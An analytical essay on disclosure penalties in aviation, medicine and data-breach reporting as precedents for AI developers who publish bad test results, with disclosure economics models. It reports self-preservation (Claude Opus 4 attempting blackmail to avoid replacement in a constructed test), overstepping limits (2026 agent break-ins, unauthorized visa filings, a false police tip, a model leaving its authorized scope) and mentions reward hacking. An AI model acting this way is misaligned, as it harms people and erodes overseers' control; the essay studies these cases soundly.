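# Disclosure penalties in medicine, aviation and data-breach reporting as precedents for AI

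## What a disclosure penalty is and what AI developers disclose

A disclosure penalty is a loss that a person or organization suffers for reporting an error or a hazard, beyond any loss caused by the error itself. A surgeon who admits a mistake may face an inquiry that a colleague who stays silent avoids. A company that announces a flaw in its product may lose buyers to a rival whose product has the same flaw. People who expect such losses report less, and the hazards they know about remain. Aviation, medicine and data-breach law have each developed rules to counter this. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem when they publish evidence that their own models behave badly, so the older rules are possible precedents.

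In aviation the rules grew out of two descents towards Dulles airport, near Washington, in late 1974. In October a controller cleared an airliner for the approach to runway 12, and its crew took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although they were still about 25 nautical miles out, where the chart required a higher altitude. They landed safely and found their mistake when they reviewed the chart afterwards. About six weeks later, on December 1, the crew of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 made the same mistake in cloud and strong wind. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided that it did not apply. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

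The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), traced what happened to the first crew's warning. That January, their airline had started a safety programme that let pilots report anonymously, and it promised not to punish anyone for what was reported. (The airline was United, according to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System that the government set up after the crash.) After the captain used the programme, the airline contacted the tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The airline's representative left believing that controllers would in future give this clearance only at about 30 nautical miles from the airport. TWA 514 later received it 44 miles out. Several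 company pilots looked at the chart and all read it correctly. The airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent a notice to its own crews, but other airlines heard nothing.

The first crew did speak up, under a promise that nobody would punish them. Their warning left the company but did not get far, because there was no adequate way to pass the lesson on after October. Most of their colleagues elsewhere had no such promise. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept unsafe conditions from the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that would give immunity to people who reported problems. No reporting scheme would have cured the FAA's slowness, which the NTSB counted among the contributing causes. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the words "cleared for the approach", so even a flawless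 report to the regulator might have changed nothing by December. The FAA also made several other changes after the crash, and its *Boeing 727-231* ranks the requirement for cockpit equipment that warns of approaching ground, rather than the reporting system, as the most significant.

### The penalty and the deserved cost

Some consequences of an error are deserved. A pilot who misreads a chart may need retraining, and a hospital that injures a patient owes compensation. One way to separate these consequences from the disclosure penalty is to ask what the party would lose if everyone's errors of that kind were equally visible. If that amount is *D* and everything the party loses after reporting is *L*, the penalty is *L* − *D*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic reports a dosing error and pays the injured patient 100,000 dollars. It then loses 40,000 dollars of business to a nearby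 clinic that makes the same error just as often but doesn't report it. The penalty is 40,000 dollars, because the clinic owed the patient the other 100,000.

This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. A clinic that could have hidden its error compares reporting with paying nothing, so it sees the whole 140,000 dollars as the cost of reporting. A remedy that gets every error reported may therefore have to waive part of what the reporter owes. Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), list this among the standing conflicts of reporting systems, under the heading "sacrificing accountability for information". Much of the debate over immunity and safe harbors is about how much accountability to give up in exchange for information.

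Measuring a penalty is harder still, because it requires comparing two parties that differ only in that one of them reported. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a different effect with almost the same name. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, describes 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants and found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. AI models seem to show part of the same bias. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a preliminary study, changed only the AI-use statement on 150 conference submissions and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement credited AI with all the work, but there was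 no significant drop when it said AI had only assisted.

This "AI disclosure penalty" falls on people who admit to using AI. They have not reported an error or a hazard, so the figures cannot be applied to safety reporting. The design does isolate the effect of disclosure, which is not possible with a working airline or hospital. The text stays the same, only the statement about AI use changes, and the penalty is the difference in rating.

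### Four channels and three audiences

The losses a reporter may face fall into four groups, according to who imposes them: official sanction, litigation, lost reputation or business, and blame of individuals. Barach and Small reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine for lessons that hospitals could use, and their table of barriers to reporting includes examples of each. An authority may investigate or censure the reporter, or suspend a licence and so cut off the income that depends on it. Injured people may sue, and malpractice premiums may rise. Bad publicity can cost a hospital revenue and contracts for patient care. Individuals may face reprisals, lose their jobs or fear getting colleagues into trouble, and these pressures together sustain a code of silence.

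Different people can close each channel. A regulator can promise not to use its own sanctions, a legislature can keep a document out of court, and an employer can promise not to dismiss anyone. But nobody can order customers to stay, so legal promises work poorly against the third channel, which is the one a company is most exposed to when it publishes bad news about a product it is selling.

People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to penalties. The same table lists extra work and scepticism, and the paper also mentions doubts about whether existing reporting systems achieve anything. It cites estimates that between 50% and 96% of adverse events in medicine go unreported each year, which cover penalties and these other causes combined.

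Who receives the report matters as much as what it contains. A regulator can correct a faulty procedure for everyone, and it can also punish. Peers (other pilots, hospitals or developers) need to learn quickly what went wrong, but have little need to know who was involved. The public needs names, because patients cannot choose between hospitals or hold one to account if reports do not identify them.

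A remedy that suits one of these audiences can therefore fail another. After TWA 514, the FAA recognized that pilots would not trust a reporting system run by the body that enforced the rules, so it had NASA, which had no power to punish them, collect the reports. That arrangement serves peers well but doesn't help a passenger choose an airline. A public register of named errors would help the passenger, but it would give every pilot a reason to leave out embarrassing details. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, by NASA ASRS, describes the drawbacks of keeping reports inside one company: fear of liability distorts the inquiry, managers may suppress what makes them look bad, and the rest of the industry never learns the lesson.

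### The remedies and their terms

In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who made the report but removes the reporter's identity before sharing the lesson, whereas in anonymous reporting nobody knows who made it. CIRAS, an independent British scheme that takes safety concerns from rail staff, prefers confidential reporting because its analysts can ask the reporter follow-up questions, pass back the company's answer and let the reporter question that answer, none of which is possible with an anonymous report. The analysts destroy the identifying details once the case closes. Barach and Small add that anonymous reports may be unreliable and that anonymity is sometimes hard to guarantee, though they accept that a new scheme may need anonymity until people trust the recipient.

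Confidentiality often comes with limited immunity, which is a promise to waive a specified sanction for a reported act, except in certain listed cases. The aviation system excludes criminal acts, intentional unsafe acts and accidents.

The second remedy is the safe harbor, a rule that protects a party from a specified liability if the party meets certain conditions. For example, a hospital might avoid a fine if it reports an error within a set number of days. Lawmakers can add an evidentiary privilege, which keeps a document or statement from being used in court.

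Immunity removes a sanction, while privilege keeps a piece of evidence out of a lawsuit. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes an example of each. The FAA gave immunity to aviation staff who reported to NASA. Immunity doesn't stop others from using the facts, so a pilot whom the regulator has spared may still face a passenger's lawsuit. When the Department of Veterans Affairs copied the model for its hospitals, it relied on a federal statute that protects its safety data from legal discovery, the procedure by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. This privilege doesn't remove liability, so an injured patient can still sue and can win with other evidence.

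Mandatory uniform disclosure, the third remedy, requires every covered party to report the same facts, in the same form, in response to the same trigger. It is meant to reduce the part of the loss that comes from being the only one to disclose, without waiving any penalty. If a nearby clinic must publish its dosing errors too, patients have no reason to move there, and the first clinic keeps its 40,000 dollars. This works only if both clinics look equally hard for their errors.

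### What an alignment finding is

AI developers disclose several kinds of bad news, and the remedies suit some kinds better than others. An incident occurs when a system causes harm or takes an unauthorized action in the world. A near miss could have become an incident but did not. Barach and Small require it to be indistinguishable from the harmful event in everything except the outcome, and the October descent towards Dulles meets that test almost perfectly. An alignment finding is a result showing that a model tends to act against its developer's or user's intentions, and it usually comes from a test built to reveal this.

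Developers publish such findings mainly in system cards, the documents that present a model's test results at release. Anthropic (2025) issued one card for both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It covers pre-release safety tests, the models' behaviour when users try to break the company's usage policy, and the risks of a model operating a computer or writing code by itself. It also covers "reward hacking", in which a model meets a task's scoring criteria without achieving the task's purpose. For the first time, Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment and an assessment of the models' welfare.

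One test in that card shows how a developer arrives at an alignment finding. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often attempted blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. According to the passage of the card that Willison reproduces on his weblog, it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not share them.

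The engineer was fictional, so no one was harmed and the test was not an incident. It was not a near miss either, because it differed from real blackmail in far more than its outcome. Anthropic had invented the company, planted the affair and told the model to think about its goals. The 84% is a rate within that one constructed scenario, not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. It does show that the tendency exists and that particular conditions bring it out, which a developer needs to know to correct it.

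The difference affects who can report. An incident usually has a victim or a witness, so outsiders can report it. Kris Shrishak (2023), of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, observed that catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, and proposed a confidential scheme, modelled on aviation's, to collect near misses as well. Before a model's release, hardly anyone besides the people who ran the test can report an alignment finding, so a problem will usually go unreported if they withhold the finding or never run the test.

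Policy proposals already treat these cases separately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends more public information about testing before deployment, and a separate adverse event reporting system for harms that appear afterwards. Results in a system card belong in the first category. The report also supports safe harbors for third-party evaluators, but these would not protect a developer that publishes a bad result about its own model.

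A system card goes to all three audiences at once, under the developer's name. The general press was covering the blackmail test by May 23, 2025, the day after the release. Fortune (2025) and Axios, in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), both explained that the scenario was fictional, though the Axios headline omitted this. Such coverage puts a developer at risk of losing reputation and customers, but it is not evidence that Anthropic lost any customers.

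## What followed when AI developers disclosed bad results

Anthropic drew negative attention for the blackmail test of May 2025 and for a separate test in the same system card, in which Claude Opus 4 alerted the authorities to what it classed as unethical use. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, from Fortune's AI newsletter and reprinted by Today Headline, describes a backlash on social media. Some people said such results made users distrust both the model and the company.

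The criticism of Anthropic was close to a penalty for disclosure alone, since the tests harmed nobody and a rival whose model behaved the same way could have avoided criticism by not publishing. It is unknown how much the criticism hurt Anthropic.

The newsletter's author worried that the backlash would make other companies less forthcoming, and mentioned two that already were. Google had published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Both cases date from March and April 2025, before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the backlash cannot explain them. Both companies were also criticized for disclosing too little, and an expert on AI governance called Google's card "meager" and "worrisome". A developer therefore has to weigh the criticism it will get for publishing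 against the criticism for holding back.

In 2026 developers had worse news to disclose, because their models had begun to enter real systems during tests. These were incidents rather than alignment findings, so the people affected could notice them too.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It said so publicly on July 21, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

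On July 30 Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests that the company had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests went back to April. By October Anthropic put the number of models involved in such break-ins at four, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

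Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts in July, starting with those from cybersecurity tests. It later widened the search to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in October it disclosed several less serious cases. In one, a model that should have filled in a practice form sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. In another, a model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

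Accounts differ on whether 19 of the 20 visa applications were filed in August 2025 or August 2026. PJ Media's opinion piece *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated the 19 to August 2025 and the last one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. Anthropic told officials on October 8, 2026, so the oldest application had gone unreported for either more than 13 months or about five.

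| Incident | Who found it | Time from event to disclosure | Disclosed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | Hugging Face; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | 8 to 10 days | The public | A Senate inquiry; OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Apparently Anthropic, in its review | Up to about four months | The public | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some training |
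| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in its review | About 5 months or more than 13 | US officials and the public | A White House warning to all developers |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | Anthropic | 81 days | The police and the public | Police criticism of the delay |

In the Philadelphia case, the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the company told the police on October 7. Detection took 72 of the 81 days, and notification took the other nine. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that delay occurred because Anthropic was slow to look at its own records, and a faster reporting procedure would have saved at most nine days.

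### Disclosure, delay or conduct

Silence would have been easiest in the October cases, because the State Department processed none of the applications and a spam filter caught the false tip before any investigator saw it. Both recipients seem to have learned what had happened from Anthropic.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force only days old, responded, taking the visa applications as its first case. HuffPost Greece reported that it described the incidents as unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems. It also told developers to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and prevent a repeat, and said the process was "not optional". The following week, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with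 a 120-day clock*).

Taken literally, these statements condemn the conduct and the delay and demand more disclosure, and they carried no penalty. PJ Media noted that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, although one of its leaders is now designing a reporting process for developers.

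Like the clinic that could have hidden its dosing error, Anthropic had a reason to keep quiet. Disclosure brought it a rebuke and headlines that it would probably have avoided by saying nothing. The officials were criticizing the delay, but a company that had never reviewed its old transcripts would have had no late discovery to report and would have escaped that criticism.

Two federal inquiries also relate to the summer's incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI admitted its part, so it is hard to attribute the inquiry to OpenAI's admission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure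 (Axios, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026), so the disclosure cannot have caused it, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model's behaviour caused this setback, which would have happened even if the newspapers had never heard of the tests. The same is true of the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in and of Anthropic's decision in October to cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

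Some delays even make good publicity. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The harshest official treatment of any developer this year arose from a dispute over terms of use, not from a bad test result. In February President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court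 held in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The experience gives the company some reason to fear retaliation for what it says in public.

The same caution applies to much of the hostile comment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Trump has called developers' warnings about AI "a hoax", and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that if the laboratories cannot contain their experiments "we have to shut the labs down". Trump was attacking predictions. Huang was objecting to poor containment, though he could hardly have done so if developers had disclosed no containment failures.

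Disclosure may also expose a company to lawsuits. A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they help anyone trying to prevent another incident. GovAI, a research organization that Hoefer cites, has recommended finding ways to encourage candid and early reports, and some proposals would do this by limiting liability.

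These cases do not measure the penalty for disclosure, because there is no comparison group of developers whose models did the same things but who said nothing. If those developers kept the secret, nobody can study them. If somebody exposed them, their cases show only what happens to companies that get caught.

The two July cases are the closest available comparison. Both involved real break-ins, but a victim revealed OpenAI's, while Anthropic reported its own. OpenAI became the subject of the Senate inquiry, and the FTC is investigating both companies. The difference could mean that officials go easier on a company that comes forward, but it could also reflect the incidents' different scale or the attention each had already attracted. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

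### Revenue after the disclosures

Customers can punish a developer without waiting for officials to act. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage at relatively short notice. If the disclosures had driven many of them away, the effect should have been visible in the company's sales within months.

Anthropic's sales kept rising. Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

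However, quarterly revenue growth fell to 45% in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins. The figures imply growth of nearly 150% in the previous quarter, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second. thezvi mainly blames the products, saying that customers disliked several of the Claude models then on sale, another had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Others blame seasonal demand. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, which fits the product explanation.

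OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. Its agents caused the most conspicuous incident of the summer, yet thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), reported that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion at the end of September, compared with a figure of more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. The later figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two may not be comparable.

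These numbers rule out a mass departure of customers, but not a smaller loss. If the disclosures cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter sales, revenue without them would have been about $17.7 billion instead of $16.8 billion, and growth about 53% instead of 45%. Nobody looking at the totals could distinguish that loss of almost $900 million from the effect of one unpopular model. A company can therefore grow very fast and still face a disclosure penalty large enough to influence what it publishes next time.

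### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 prospectus became public on October 26, when the company filed to sell shares for the first time. US law requires companies going public to tell investors what might go wrong, and Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages to do so, nearly 70,000 words by Axios's count. Meta's filing had 15,600 words of risk factors, and that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400. Jay Ritter, who specializes in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly include long, wide-ranging lists of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Listing a risk shows that the company thinks a loss is possible, not that it has happened.

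None of the risk factors that reporters picked out concerns publishing safety results, though the filing is long and may contain one they didn't mention. The closest is Anthropic's warning that if people perceive its models as manipulative, the result could be public concern, regulatory scrutiny, litigation and damage to its reputation, whether or not any real harm occurs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. An alignment finding such as the 2025 blackmail test creates this kind of risk because it gives people a reason for alarm even though no one was harmed.

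Anthropic lists blackmail among the risk factors, and reporters interpreted the passage differently. Mills read it as saying that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK read it as a warning about advanced future systems, not the current Claude. Anthropic's 2025 system card supports the claim that such behaviour has already occurred, at least in a constructed test.

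Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm, in a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If that is right, part of the loss from an incident falls on competitors who had nothing to do with it. A developer that reports an incident is then at less of a disadvantage against its rivals than the clinic that lost patients to its neighbour, but the rivals also have a reason to prefer that it keep quiet.

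Anthropic was most explicit about the risks of speaking on policy. It warned that its public statements on AI regulation could lead government bodies to target it selectively, possibly with investigations, licensing restrictions and visa action against its staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The company said its executives' positions and statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cited Politico. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could harm its reputation however the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases. These risks come from advocacy and from refusing a customer's terms, but the warnings suggest that Anthropic thinks public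 controversy could lose it business, which would also apply to controversy over a test result.

Anthropic also claims that openness has benefits. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, its product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Fortune's newsletter that sharing safety standards pushes other laboratories to improve, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". According to Wang and Soni, it also conceded that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Investors were still hoping for a valuation of about $2 trillion after a summer of disclosures of bad results, so candor had evidently not driven them away. It is impossible to tell from one company with fast-growing sales whether candor raised the valuation.

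Mills called Anthropic's prospectus unusually candid. thezvi, who read it closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If thezvi is right, Anthropic became more guarded in the document where its wording most directly affected what investors would pay.

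## Why penalties reduce both reporting and testing

Economists have studied a simple version of the developer's problem since about 1980. A seller knows how good its product is, buyers don't, and the seller decides what to tell them. The first results implied that a seller would reveal almost everything even if no law required it. Later work identified conditions under which sellers reveal less, and companies that test their own AI models meet several of them.

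### Why silence should give a seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can leave the box blank or print a claim about the number, but any claim must be true. A buyer who sees a blank box can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst the label allows, so the seller does best by printing the exact number.

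Economists call this unraveling. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5 for any product. Firms above 0.5 would gain by disclosing, and once they did, the average among the silent firms would fall to 0.25. Firms above 0.25 would disclose next, and so on, until only the worst firm had nothing to gain by disclosing.

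Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer treats any gap as bad news, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

On this account, a disclosure law adds nothing to a ban on lying. But Grossman assumes that disclosing and checking a fact cost nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." These assumptions fit simple goods such as apples better than expertise. Grossman remarks that to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, a doctor might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. An alignment finding, such as the rate at which a model attempts blackmail in one fictional office, is also hard to explain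 to a customer.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Readers of a long system card are in a similar position if they read only the summary.

### When disclosure is costly

Unraveling stops early if disclosure costs the seller something. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) reviews this literature, including his 1983 model, in which managers disclose only news that is good enough to justify the cost. Investors know that the withheld news is worse than average, but this is not enough to make managers disclose it.

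In the example with quality between 0 and 1, suppose that disclosure costs 0.1 and that firms below some threshold *t* stay silent. Their average quality is *t*/2, so buyers pay them *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold would get *t* − 0.1 by disclosing. The two amounts are equal when *t* is 0.2, so the worst fifth of firms stay silent. The threshold is always twice the cost, so no firm discloses when the cost reaches 0.5.

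In Verrecchia's model, every firm that discloses pays the cost, whether its news is good or bad. He finds the loss from giving away proprietary information the most compelling example of this cost, and firms with good news suffer it too. A disclosure penalty usually falls only on bad news, but that makes little difference. If only firms below 0.5 had to pay the 0.1, the threshold would still be 0.2, because firms close to the threshold would face the same choice as before.

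Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result by Verrecchia that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms them more. A developer would therefore find it easier to withhold an ambiguous test result than a clear one.

### When outsiders cannot tell what a firm knows

Even when disclosure is free, a firm can stay silent if buyers are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Duke University's lecture slides, *Disclosure models* (2025), attribute the silence in such cases to the "benefit of doubt". Managers with bad news can pass for managers who have no information.

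Suppose that each firm has a probability *q* of knowing its own quality, and that a firm that doesn't know cannot prove its ignorance. Informed firms below a threshold *t* stay silent. The silent group then contains two kinds of firm:

- uninformed firms, which make up a share 1 − *q* of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2;
- informed firms with bad news, which make up a share *q*·*t* of all firms and have an average quality of *t*/2.

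Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay every silent firm the average quality of the whole group:

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*·*t*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q*·*t*]

An informed firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking, which earns it *t*, and by staying silent. Setting the average equal to *t* and collecting the terms gives

*q*·*t*²/2 + (1 − *q*)·*t* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0

and the positive solution is *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

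| Chance that a firm is informed (*q*) | Informed firms stay silent below (*t*) | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When nine firms in ten are informed, almost a quarter of the informed firms still hide what they know. Uninformed firms have an average quality of 0.5, but buyers offer them only 0.24 because most firms that stay silent are hiding what they know.

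This example has no disclosure penalty. A firm of quality 0.1 that reveals its quality sells for 0.1, which is what the product is worth, so it stays silent to avoid a loss it deserves. A penalty would keep more firms silent. If disclosure also carries a penalty of 0.1 and *q* is 0.9, the threshold for disclosing rises from 0.24 to 0.35. Immunity or confidentiality that removed the whole penalty would bring the threshold back only to 0.24. Lowering it further requires outsiders to become more certain that firms have results to report, and once they are sure, unraveling begins again.

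Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI developer has run. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the missing card did not show whether the company had run few tests or disliked the results. Bad news from another source could reveal more. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), managers who have withheld a moderately bad result may release it once investors independently learn of bad news and fear something worse. The release then shows that the managers had been withholding the result. Similarly, a developer that promptly answers an outsider's alarming discovery with milder results of its own might reveal that it had been withholding them.

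### The decision to test

In these models, firms become informed by chance, but a company can choose whether to run a test. Matthews and Postlewaite studied that choice in 1985. As Verrecchia describes their paper, a manager decides whether to gather information that would fully reveal the firm's earnings, and the paper examines how a duty to report that information affects the decision.

Dye's case shows how such a duty can discourage testing. Suppose that *q* is 0.5 and that firms may hide bad results. A firm that tests sells for its true quality if that is above 0.414, and otherwise stays silent and gets 0.414. It gets 0.586 on average, while a firm that doesn't test gets 0.414, so the test is worth about 0.17. Now suppose that the law requires firms to publish all their results. Buyers then know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they pay it 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average,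 because it can no longer hide a bad result. Testing no longer raises a firm's average price, so no firm will test if testing costs anything.

In that example, though, little is lost when the testing stops, because the tests improved no products and only moved money between firms. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise a thing's value. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In his model, only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. Since an AI developer is a seller, this counts against exempting it from a duty to disclose.

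Later work weakens Shavell's conclusion. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome when owners know more about their assets than buyers do even before they investigate, as is often the case. AI developers fit this description well, since they have watched their model throughout its training.

Shavell later returned to the question with Polinsky in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), which studies firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Mandatory disclosure tells customers more of what firms know, but the firms learn less. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and those that get good results publish them. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which one is.

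They also find that firms required to disclose their results will usually test too little, because much of the benefit of better information goes to customers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Letting firms hide bad results makes testing more valuable to them, so it can partly correct the shortfall in testing.

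### A worked example with a repair

Testing is worth more to a developer that can fix the flaws it finds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 0.3 chance of containing a certain flaw. A test costs 1 and always finds the flaw if it is there. Fixing the flaw is worth 10 to the developer, and disclosing it brings a penalty of 8.

If an organization can test privately and repair the flaw quietly, a 0.3 chance of a discovery worth 10, minus 1 for the test, makes testing worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.0. If it must disclose what it finds, the penalty reduces the value of each discovery to 2. Testing is then worth 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4, so the organization is better off not testing.

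| Rule | Calculation | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing and quiet repair | 0.3 × 10 − 1 | 2.0 |
| Compulsory disclosure, penalty of 8 | 0.3 × (10 − 8) − 1 | −0.4 |
| Compulsory disclosure, penalty of 3 | 0.3 × (10 − 3) − 1 | 1.1 |

Under the second rule the developer does not test, so the public learns nothing and the flaw stays in the model. Private testing would at least have led to a repair. Polinsky and Shavell call disclosure duties "self-defeating" if they discourage testing so much that firms have little to disclose.

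Cutting the penalty to 3 makes testing worthwhile again, and the developer then fixes and discloses any flaw it finds. To find the break-even penalty, divide the cost of the test by the chance of a flaw and subtract the result from the gain from the repair, which gives 10 − 1/0.3, or about 6.7. The break-even penalty is lower for rarer flaws, falling to 5 if the chance is 0.2. As the penalty rose, developers would therefore stop testing for unlikely flaws first, even if those flaws were just as serious. If the penalty were above 10, a developer would refuse even a free test, because the penalty for each flaw it found would exceed the gain from repairing it.

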